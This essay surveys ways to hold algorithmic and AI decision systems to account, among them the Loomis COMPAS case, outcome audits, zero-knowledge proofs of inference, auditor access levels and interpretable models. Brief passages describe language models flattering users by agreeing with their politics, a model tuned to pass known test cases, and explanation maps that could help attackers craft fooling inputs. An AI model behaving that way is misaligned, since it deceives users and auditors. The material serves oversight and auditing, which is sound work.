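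Pamuk would focus less on explaining each decision and more on giving the public an account of the whole system. A popular kind of explanation, the counterfactual, tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. This shows the parents how to get what they want, but they can hardly refuse the advice and can't question whether it makes sense, so the state also gains power over how they live. Pamuk sees a different problem with publishing technical details. Ordinary people need experts to interpret them, and these experts often work for the companies that built the system.

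She therefore wants officials to defend their choices in public: what they set the system up to achieve, how well its designers trained it to do that, and who gains and loses. Her best example is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the UK when the pandemic cancelled the exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and strong students at large state schools lost most. An explanation of one student's grade wouldn't have revealed this pattern. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the results. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned.

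Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was far more open about its child-welfare model. It published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers have used this material to argue over whether the model is biased. Pamuk complains that officials never defended their aims in a forum that reached the families affected, but she concedes that a public defence works only if people are paying attention and can sanction officials. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom* (2019) sets the same condition in its subtitle: "no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

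These positions conflict less than their criticisms of transparency suggest. The agency head owes the kind of justification Pamuk describes, an outsider checks it through Loi and Spielkamp's audit, and the officer reads Herrera and Calderón's fitted explanation before she signs. The real dispute begins when an agency substitutes one for another. A claimant who asks why her payments stopped can't learn the reason from a speech about the aims of fraud detection or from an auditor's certificate.

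### What may an organisation withhold, and from whom?

Vendors and agencies defend secrecy mainly by citing trade secrets, privacy, security and the danger that people will game the system. Each concern is about what a particular audience would do with the information, and that audience seldom includes the person who has to sign the decision.

The best-known dispute over trade secrets concerns Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged in connection with a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge referred to the report when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, considered the way the program weighted factors a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge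 could see it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds and would have given the same sentence without it. The court also required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the company keeps its weighting secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". She recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and had got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

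In Creel's terms, Loomis could check part of the run but could not see the algorithm. Seeing the algorithm might not have been enough, either. Creel notes that scores of this kind often rely on earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offences, the scores will reflect that disparity, and nobody can detect it from the algorithm or the code without knowing where the data came from.

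The court's reasoning about the judge is troubling, because he didn't need the score unless it affected the sentence, and if it did, he owed Loomis a reason he couldn't give. A judge who reads the warning learns that some information is missing, which is useful, but still doesn't have that information.

Northpointe didn't need this outcome to protect its commercial interest. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, but a company can show it to a customer or a court under a duty of confidentiality and keep it secret from everyone else. Zednik, who is fairly sympathetic to providers, says that a person's data belongs to the person, while the structures that process it belong to the provider. Even then, the provider can keep secret how its system works and still owe people an explanation of why it produced a given result. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish the model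 online, but a poor reason to withhold the relevant factors from a judge or a benefits officer. The EU's highest court has since held that a company can't settle the matter just by asserting a trade secret.

The privacy objection to publishing is strongest for training data, because the fraud model learned from the records of thousands of other claimants. The officer needs only the data about the claimant in front of her, most of which is already in the file. The engineer and the auditor may need the other records, and an agency can give them access under confidentiality. Deciding what to disclose is harder when a score went up because a neighbour reported the claimant. The officer has to know about the report to judge whether it is malicious. The claimant should hear enough to answer the allegation, but the agency may have good reason to withhold the neighbour's name.

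Detailed explanations can also help attackers. Zednik describes maps that show which parts of an input most influenced the output. He notes that a hacker could use one to design an input that looks normal but fools the system. An agency should therefore be careful about who gets these maps, and even more careful about who gets the model's weights. A list of the main factors in one claim carries much less risk, especially if it stays inside the agency.

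Governments make a broader security argument when they refuse to give any reasons. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to find foreign students whose social media posts supported terrorist groups. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half, and says the students received no evidence or grounds for the decisions. Some of that evidence may have been sensitive, which might justify a closed hearing but couldn't justify keeping the grounds from the official who revoked the visa.

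The risk of gaming is the only reason to withhold information that also applies to the accountable party. The usual worry is that fraudulent claimants who learn that late forms raise the score will file on time. This is often harmless, because the agency wants people to file on time anyway. Gaming does matter when the factor is only a sign of fraud, such as an unusual pattern of bank transfers, because a fraudster can change the pattern and continue the fraud. The agency might then tell a claimant which transfers it is asking about but leave the general pattern out of its public documents.

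But officers can game a model too. An officer who knows that a certain box adds ten points can tick it or leave it blank to get the score she wants for a claimant she pities or dislikes. If the agency hid the factors from her, she would again be signing decisions without knowing the reasons for them. It would be better to show her the factors only after she has entered the facts, and to record anything she changes afterwards.

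## Can anyone be held to account if the system stays closed?

If outsiders can hold an agency to account without opening its model, the risks of exposing trade secrets and helping people game the model are much less of a problem. An auditor could count the model's mistakes. The agency could prove mathematically that it had applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. Or a court could make the vendor pay for the harm and leave the vendor to find out what went wrong.

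### Counting the mistakes

Researchers were auditing closed decision-makers by their results long before AI. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1991 study in which car dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men, even when all the buyers bargained the same way. A buyer who sees her whole negotiation still can't detect this, because she never sees what the dealer would have offered somebody else.

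Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the fraud model treats people born abroad worse than others. She draws a random sample of 1,000 honest claimants from each group and runs their files through the model.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged as fraudulent | 40 | 80 |
| Rate of wrongful flags | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |

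The gap is four percentage points, and an honest person born abroad is twice as likely (8 ÷ 4 = 2) to lose her payments. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the model treated the groups alike, an auditor would find a gap this large only about once in 6,000 audits. Allowing for sampling error, the true ratio is probably between 1.4 and 2.9.

The auditor has established this without reading any code, and the vendor can't object that the model is too complicated for her to judge. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for such audits in general. They work on any kind of model, and their results reflect how the system behaves in practice because the auditor tests the system itself, whereas even a detailed description of the model might be wrong.

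She does have to choose what to count. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, define two common measures of fairness between groups. Statistical parity compares the share of each group that gets a given result, whatever the truth about the people in it. Equal opportunity compares only people for whom the same answer would be correct. The audit above is closer to equal opportunity, since it looks only at honest people:

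|P(flagged | honest, born abroad) − P(flagged | honest, born in the country)| = 0.04

If fraud were more common in one group, even a perfect model would fail a test of statistical parity, but it would pass this one. However, this test requires knowing who is honest. An agency that investigates only the people it has flagged can't apply it, because the agency doesn't know how many honest people it left alone. It would have to investigate a random sample of everyone.

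Statistics about a system's outcomes can have legal force. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that in most American discrimination cases, the person complaining must first offer some evidence of intentional bias. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. An outcome audit can therefore force an organisation to give reasons, which is difficult if it has bought a model it can't see into.

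Suppose an honest claimant, born abroad, had her payments stopped. At the lower rate the model would have wrongly flagged about 40 people in her group instead of 80, but nobody can tell from the figures whether she would have been among the 40. The model may use country of birth directly, or it may count changes of address, and people born abroad may move more often. Or her score may come from a mistyped date of birth. In each case she would need a different argument at the tribunal, and the agency would have a different fault to fix. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that evidence about a system's overall performance can't settle who was at fault in a particular decision.

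They think she can often get an answer without anyone opening the model. The agency could run her file again with only the two moves removed, and if the score falls below 50%, the moves made the difference. In their view, the legal questions are usually which factors mattered and whether changing one would have changed the result, and answering them doesn't require the source code.

This is the best reply defenders of closed systems have, though it requires the agency to have kept her data and the version of the model that scored her. It also works less well for the facts people care about most. Changing "born abroad" to "born here" may not change the score if the model has inferred her origins from other data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn about this themselves, and conclude that organisations must collect sensitive facts such as race to test whether a model is inferring them.

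### Sealing the rule in advance

Even if the agency published its whole model, a claimant could still wonder whether it had used that model on her. The crystal-box idea has the same weakness, since an officer who reads four factors on her screen trusts that they describe the model that ran. Kroll and colleagues wanted to remove this doubt while keeping the rule secret.

They start with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A computer can calculate from any file a short string of characters to publish and a key to keep. Nobody can work out the file from the string, or find a different file and key that fit the same string. Whoever published the string can later produce the file and the key, and anyone can check that the file is the original.

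The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. In a classroom example that Kroll and colleagues repeat, two millionaires agree that the richer one will pay for lunch, and such a proof lets them find out who that is without either disclosing her wealth. Applied to the fraud model, the scheme would go like this:

1. Before it decides any claims, the agency publishes a commitment to the model, for example in an official gazette.
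2. For each claimant, it publishes a commitment to the data it used and another to the score it reached.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed model, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed score.
4. If the claimant appeals, the tribunal can order the agency to open the envelopes, in a closed hearing if necessary, and check the contents against what it published.

If an agency refuses to open an envelope or has lost the key, it has visibly broken its promise, and the tribunal can assume that the contents would count against it.

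A provider can prove something about a calculation without letting anyone else see it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how most current systems do this for neural networks. The provider writes the model's work as a long series of additions and multiplications, and encodes the results of each layer as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. So if the person checking picks a point at random from *p* possibilities, a false polynomial passes the check with probability at most *d*/*p*, and *p* is enormous.

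The checker starts from the model's answer and works back to the input, using such random tests to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before. Much of this work is checking very large sums. A method called sumcheck can check a sum of 2^*m* terms in only *m* rounds of questions, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. The provider mixes random numbers into its commitments so that the checker learns nothing about the model's weights from its answers to these questions.

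Kroll and colleagues worked out how their design would apply to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 green cards a year. Some applicants suspected that the government picked its friends, and programming errors caused it to announce the wrong results at first in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the code wouldn't have let anyone repeat the draw, because the program took its random numbers from the computer it ran on. Publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants. Under the proposed design, the State Department would seal its code and the applications, build the random number partly from values that outsiders supply, and prove that the sealed code produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues concede that it is harder to prove that every entry belongs to a real person, so a corrupt official might still slip in false ones.

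A successful proof establishes what Kroll and his coauthors call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and then applied it to everyone. They say plainly that the proof doesn't show that the rule is good. Kroll later distinguished whether a system follows the rules laid down for it from whether those are the right rules.

The Dutch tax authority could have produced a valid proof for every family, and each would have shown that a model using nationality had run as designed. If the Post Office had sealed each branch's Horizon transactions every evening, someone could have detected any later changes by Fujitsu. But a proof that Horizon ran as written would have been valid even when bugs in its code caused errors.

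An agency can extend the method to prove, for instance, that a claimant's score would have been the same if she had been a man. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools still can't rule out discriminatory results, because the causes often lie in society and not in the code. If women's records differ from men's because employers treated them differently, a model that ignores sex can still reproduce the effect, and someone has to compare outcomes for women and men to detect it.

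### What a proof costs

Zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for large models when Kroll and colleagues wrote, and proofs for language models still take a lot of computation. Sanjaya and colleagues ran an existing proof system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to produce its response, and the proof for 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made the proof up to 6.84 times faster by splitting it into parts that run side by side.

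*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes around 15 minutes to produce a single proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Proving times are falling. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, though the systems' developers measured these figures themselves on different machines. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's for each parameter and token. Some of that gain comes from a faster graphics card, and Sable doesn't yet hide the model's weights, so it wouldn't suit a vendor who wants to keep a model secret.

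Another way to save money is to check less. In the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider seals a record of the activity of every unit in the network. The client picks one unit in the output at random and checks that its value follows from the units feeding into it:

*a*<sub>j</sub> = φ(Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>j</sub> is the unit's activity, the *w*<sub>ij</sub> are the weights on its inputs, and φ is a fixed function. She then picks one of those inputs, checks it the same way, and repeats this until she reaches the original data. This takes milliseconds. In their experiments the check always caught a provider that had substituted a model with very different behaviour, but it might miss a subtler cheat. Each check also reveals a little of the model. They recommend it where there are many queries and a penalty for cheating, conditions that fit a benefits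 agency fairly well.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) takes a related approach, using full cryptographic proofs for a random selection of layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

The computation needed for proofs is probably not the main obstacle for the fraud model, because a program that scores claimants on a few hundred items of data is tiny compared with a language model. The agency could also publish commitments for every decision and calculate a proof only for claimants who ask for one.

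A vendor can prove something about a model's fairness while keeping the model secret. Zhang and colleagues do this from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as how far the groups' averages differ. Their system took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Other schemes prove that a sealed model did well on a particular set of test cases, but such a proof can mislead even when the cryptography works perfectly. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, trained a model that scored over 99% on test cases its developer had known in advance and under 30% on fresh ones of the same kind. The auditor should therefore choose the test cases after the vendor has sealed the model.

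### Paying without explaining

Under strict liability, a defendant pays because it caused an injury, whether or not it was careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite American product law, under which someone hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone examining how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The law puts the burden of testing on manufacturers because they have the money and the expertise. Strict liability for AI would give a vendor good reason to look inside its own system, even if no court ever did.

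The European Union is about to apply a version of this to software. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if no one proves they were at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Their rules may not be stricter or looser than the Directive's, except where it allows this.

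The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, which would be hopeless with many closed systems without help. Under the Directive, once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and will presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

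A manufacturer can therefore no longer count on complexity to defeat a claim, and may even regret being unable to explain its own product. It can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence recalls Matthias's responsibility gap, but countries can remove it for some products.

None of this helps the benefits claimant much. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone. She might qualify if the stopped payments made her ill, but she would be suing the vendor, even though the agency chose the 50% threshold. Any right she has to reasons comes from other laws, such as data protection law.

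Compensation is only part of accountability as Bovens defines it, because a company can pay in full without explaining or justifying anything. Many victims would settle for the money, but a claimant whom an agency has wrongly called a fraud may also want it to admit the mistake.

### When is a good record enough?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees such as the proofs behind encryption.

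| Tool | Where they think it works | Where it fails | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | Both the problem and its solution can be stated exactly | Most real situations, which can't be | The agency applied one fixed rule to everybody |
| Statistical evidence | People can define a bad outcome exactly, and can wait for some to happen and count them | Nobody can fully define the aim in advance | The model wrongly flags 4% of one group and 8% of the other |
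| Explanation | The aims are unclear or incomplete, and the data may be wrong | Giving reasons is impossible, or costs more than it is worth | The two moves took this claimant over the threshold |

They don't want explanations everywhere, and where little is at stake they would rather have accuracy. A designer who has to make a system explainable may reject a more accurate one, and staff may choose a worse option because it is easier to defend. But by their own criteria, stopping somebody's income calls for an explanation. That person's file may contain mistakes, and no programmer can list every good excuse for a late form.

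The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He would rather have careful tests showing that a system is accurate at a particular task, and limits on using it for anything else, than an explanation that might be wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London considers this normal in medicine, where knowledge of causes is often patchy and convincing theories have supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

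His warning about convincing theories also applies to the benefits officer. "She moved twice and filed late" sounds like a reason to suspect fraud, and an officer who reads it may stop looking for a mistake.

But people trust medicines because of a kind of evidence that agencies seldom collect. In a good trial, researchers follow both the patients who got the drug and those who didn't. An agency that stops people's payments rarely learns which of them were honest, because someone too ill or discouraged to appeal looks the same in its records as someone who was guilty. If the lawsuit's allegations are true, hardly anyone appealed UnitedHealth's decisions. Doctors can also monitor a patient and change the drug if it isn't working, but the officer has no similar way to check her decision after she signs it. Even with better records, Chesterman's distinction between medicines and legal decisions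 would still apply.

### How far should an auditor be able to look?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outcome testing is a useful check on AI systems but not a sufficient one. The paper distinguishes several levels of access, each of which would let an auditor learn different things about the fraud model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she might learn about the fraud model |
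|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She submits inputs and reads outputs | The 4% and 8% rates, and the effect of changing one fact in a file |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the activity of certain units | Which parts of the model respond to changes of address |
| De facto white-box | She runs any test on the internals through the provider's computers, but can't copy the weights | Whether the model has worked out who was born abroad |
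| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal activity, and permission to retrain the model | The same, with more freedom in how she tests |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, code, internal test results and details of use | Whether past investigators had mostly pursued people born abroad |

Their main complaint is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. They illustrate this with language models that flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the internals, she can test whether the model's activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, she has much better evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to their politics. They admit that methods for reading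 internals are imperfect and hard to scale.

Companies have resisted deeper access. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because source code in machine learning shows the training method but little about the rule the system learned, as Kroll and colleagues also say. This is a reason to give auditors the weights and training data as well.

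Auditors could leak what they see, but the risk is manageable. They can work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't report a trial in which two teams audited the same system with different access, so it doesn't show how many more faults a team with more access would find. Much of its evidence also concerns attacks on image and language models, which matter more for auditing the largest AI developers than for auditing a benefits agency. In the Dutch and Horizon cases, the most useful facts were outside the system itself: the list of factors, the known bugs and the record of remote changes.

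The same may be true of the fraud model. An auditor who has found the 4% and 8% rates could spend weeks on the weights and learn that the model relies heavily on changes of address. She would learn more from the training data if it showed that investigators had spent years checking people who moved often and hardly anyone else. The agency could then retrain the model or stop using it. But the benefits officer would be no better able to answer this week's letters unless someone also changed what she sees on her screen.

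## Can a system be built so that its reasons can be read directly?

The agency could stop trying to interpret the vendor's model and give the benefits officer one she can read. Readable models are much older than neural networks, and the simplest fit on half a page.

### A sheet of points

Suppose the agency's fraud model is a short list of facts, each worth a few points, and the agency flags anyone who reaches 5.

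| Fact in the file | Points | This claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a form late | 2 | 2 |
| Changed address twice | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 5 (flagged) |

The officer can see that only the late form and the two moves produced the flag. When she phones the claimant, she learns that the form was late because of a hospital stay. She removes the 2 points, the total falls to 3, and the payments continue. If the vendor's model had flagged the claimant, she could have made the same phone call, but she would not have known whether the hospital stay should lower the 80% to 78% or to 30%.

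She is judging the sheet as well as the claimant. The 2 points reflect how people who filed late behaved in the past, and some of them were probably in hospital too. Removing both points makes sense if people with a good excuse are no more likely to commit fraud than people who file on time. The agency should put in writing which excuses count, because otherwise one officer will accept hospital stays and another won't.

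American courts use a sheet of this kind to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Judges in New Jersey consult the Public Safety Assessment, which gives points for facts such as a pending charge or a missed court date. The points for each fact are public, and the R Street Institute notes in *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* that anyone with the defendant's record can work out the score by hand in a short time. A defence lawyer can therefore redo the sum and find out whether the court has counted somebody else's conviction. Eric Loomis couldn't do this with his COMPAS score, although he could check the answers behind it.

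Doctors have written hundreds of scoring sheets by hand, which is slow. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a collaborator who spent months adding, dropping and rounding items. A program can now choose the items and points from past cases. One sheet that Rudin reproduces predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four of its five items, such as having at least two earlier arrests, add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%, so each extra point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7.

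### Rules and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Rudin gives this one, which predicts whether somebody in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
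3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

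Rules like these are abrupt. This list predicts an arrest for every man of 20, but a man with no record drops out of it on his 21st birthday. A generalised additive model replaces the sharp steps with curves:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + ... + *f*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

Each *x* is a fact about the person, and each *f* is a curve that turns that fact into an amount to add to the starting amount, *b*<sub>0</sub>. E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of fraud, and *g* converts it to a scale on which the amounts can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. Because no curve depends on any other, an analyst can plot each one and read off what each fact contributed. A points sheet is an additive model in which every curve is a step function.

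Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe an additive model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curve for age is low and flat for young people, climbs steeply after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Weld and Bansal suspect that doctors treat patients less aggressively at 86 and more aggressively once they reach 100. Some terms depend on two facts, such as age and cancer, and an analyst can plot each of these terms as a heat map.

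That model has 56 components, which is a lot to look through, but a doctor with one patient only has to read one value from each. Rystrøm and colleagues point out, however, that a regression with thousands of variables can be inspected in theory but is still more than anyone can take in.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasons that a separate explanation can't agree with a complicated model in every case, because if it did, people could discard the model and use the explanation. Anyone who relies on such explanations will therefore sometimes give a false account of a decision, a problem that readable models avoid because their calculations can be read directly.

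Rudin also thinks readable models work better for the people who use them. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to consider separately. She thinks many judges may not know this but would notice it at once on a points sheet. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of data. If clerks get 1% of items wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of five-item forms.

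None of this would persuade a claimant if readable models made many more mistakes, because a correct decision matters more to her than an explanation. The argument therefore depends on Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. Rudin says that in all her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has not met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

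Her explanation for why so many organisations still buy black boxes is mostly commercial, since a vendor can't charge much for four rules that anyone can copy. Readable models also take more work to build, because somebody has to know the field well enough to choose sensible facts, and finding a short, accurate model is a hard computing problem. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work, and offers a weaker rule under which anyone who introduces a black box must also report how accurate a readable model would be. The benefits agency could write the weaker rule into its next contract without waiting for a law.

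### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of data in which every column already means something, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. In Broward County, the short rule list predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS and made both kinds of mistake at similar rates. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model, which won a prize. She reports that readable models performed no worse than black boxes on the contest's data. In her earlier work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

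COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin herself says, no standard machine-learning method produced it. The other results are stronger but date from 2018 or earlier, and researchers have since developed neural networks specifically for data in tables. An agency can rerun the comparison on its own records, so it shouldn't assume that the old results hold for them.

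A small loss of accuracy can also affect many people. If the agency scores 10,000 claimants, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions. The readable model may still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall if officers use it to correct more than 100 mistakes, like the one the officer corrected after the hospital stay, but people who can see the reasons may not catch the errors.

Rystrøm and colleagues raise a different difficulty, that a model with few terms often scores well overall by fitting the majority and ignoring small groups and unusual cases. Suppose seasonal workers are 5% of claimants, and the points sheet is wrong about them ten percentage points more often than a neural network would be. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so anyone who compares the totals will conclude the two models are about equally good. Rystrøm and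 colleagues regard some trade-off of this kind as unavoidable. Rudin's weaker rule would work better if vendors had to report accuracy for each group separately.

Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Any set of data is limited, so many different models usually fit it almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one, and it helps least where even the best models need millions of weights.

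### Readable and wrong

The pneumonia model also learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Weld and Bansal report that patients with asthma probably survived more often because they had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The formula was fully readable and did well on test cases, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care might have sent these patients home.

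Because the model was additive, a doctor could see the mistake on a plot and set the asthma term to zero. The developers could also retrain the model with more data about each patient, such as whether they had recently seen a lung specialist. The same error could have gone unnoticed in a black box.

But people noticed this pattern because it contradicted what every doctor knows, and a readable model protects best against mistakes that look strange. A rule like "Two changes of address, 3 points" seems plausible because it is easy to imagine fraudsters moving around. If the points partly reflected whom past investigators had chosen to check, an officer who read the sheet carefully every day might never suspect it.

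The outcome a model predicts can also be a poor stand-in for the one people care about. Rudin's rule list and the points sheet for released prisoners both predict arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. Allegheny County's child-welfare model is readable too, but researchers dispute whether it is fair. It scores families from 1 to 20 using logistic regression, a simple additive model that gives each fact a fixed weight, and auditors can inspect every weight.

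### Pictures and named concepts

A photograph is made of pixels, and a points sheet that scored each pixel would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that readability needs a different definition for images. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might match the head, throat and feathers to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, multiply each similarity by a weight and add up the results. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

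A birdwatcher can follow that sum and object that the throat is the wrong colour. But an ordinary neural network measured the similarity, and she can't see how it did that. The comparisons can still expose a serious fault. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on the images to describe the type of machine. A doctor who saw the network match that word to the same word on another X-ray would know that something was wrong.

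A concept bottleneck model goes further by first predicting a set of named concepts that people have chosen, then making its decision from those alone. If the agency used one to read claimants' letters, the concepts might include "has been in hospital" and "has moved house", and a short formula would turn them into a fraud score. An officer who saw that the model had missed the hospital stay could correct that concept and get a new score.

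The weakness of this design is leakage. The model usually expresses each concept as a number, such as 0.71, and training rewards it for using the decimals to pass on any information that improves its predictions. It might learn to give "has moved house" 0.71 for people from one neighbourhood and 0.74 for people from another. The final formula would then use the neighbourhood, although it isn't one of the named concepts. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that ordinary concept bottlenecks classified one dataset very accurately, but correcting their concepts by hand didn't work. It attributes this failure to severe leakage.

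Developers can block the leak by forcing every concept to be a plain yes or no, but this may reduce accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the bottleneck can discard useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a concept model that matches a black box exactly, and ask how changing a concept affects the score.

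### Language models that people can read

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box. Many now use large language models to process letters, reports and case notes, a task that decision trees can't do.

Some researchers are trying to make the language model itself easier to read. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added named concepts to small models that sort texts into categories (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did something similar with Steerling-8B, a much larger model that writes text (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the connections inside a model (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Leonelli's Glassbox Framework would leave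 the language model as it is but no longer let it make the decision.

| Design | Size | Cost in performance | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck text classifiers | About 125 million parameters | At most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy | Sorting four collections of texts, and people's ratings of the explanations |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability | 20 small tasks in Python code, three of them explained by hand |
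| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more computation | Standard benchmarks, and how well the concepts work |
| Glassbox Framework | Not built | Unknown | Nothing yet; Leonelli works through one invented benefits claim |

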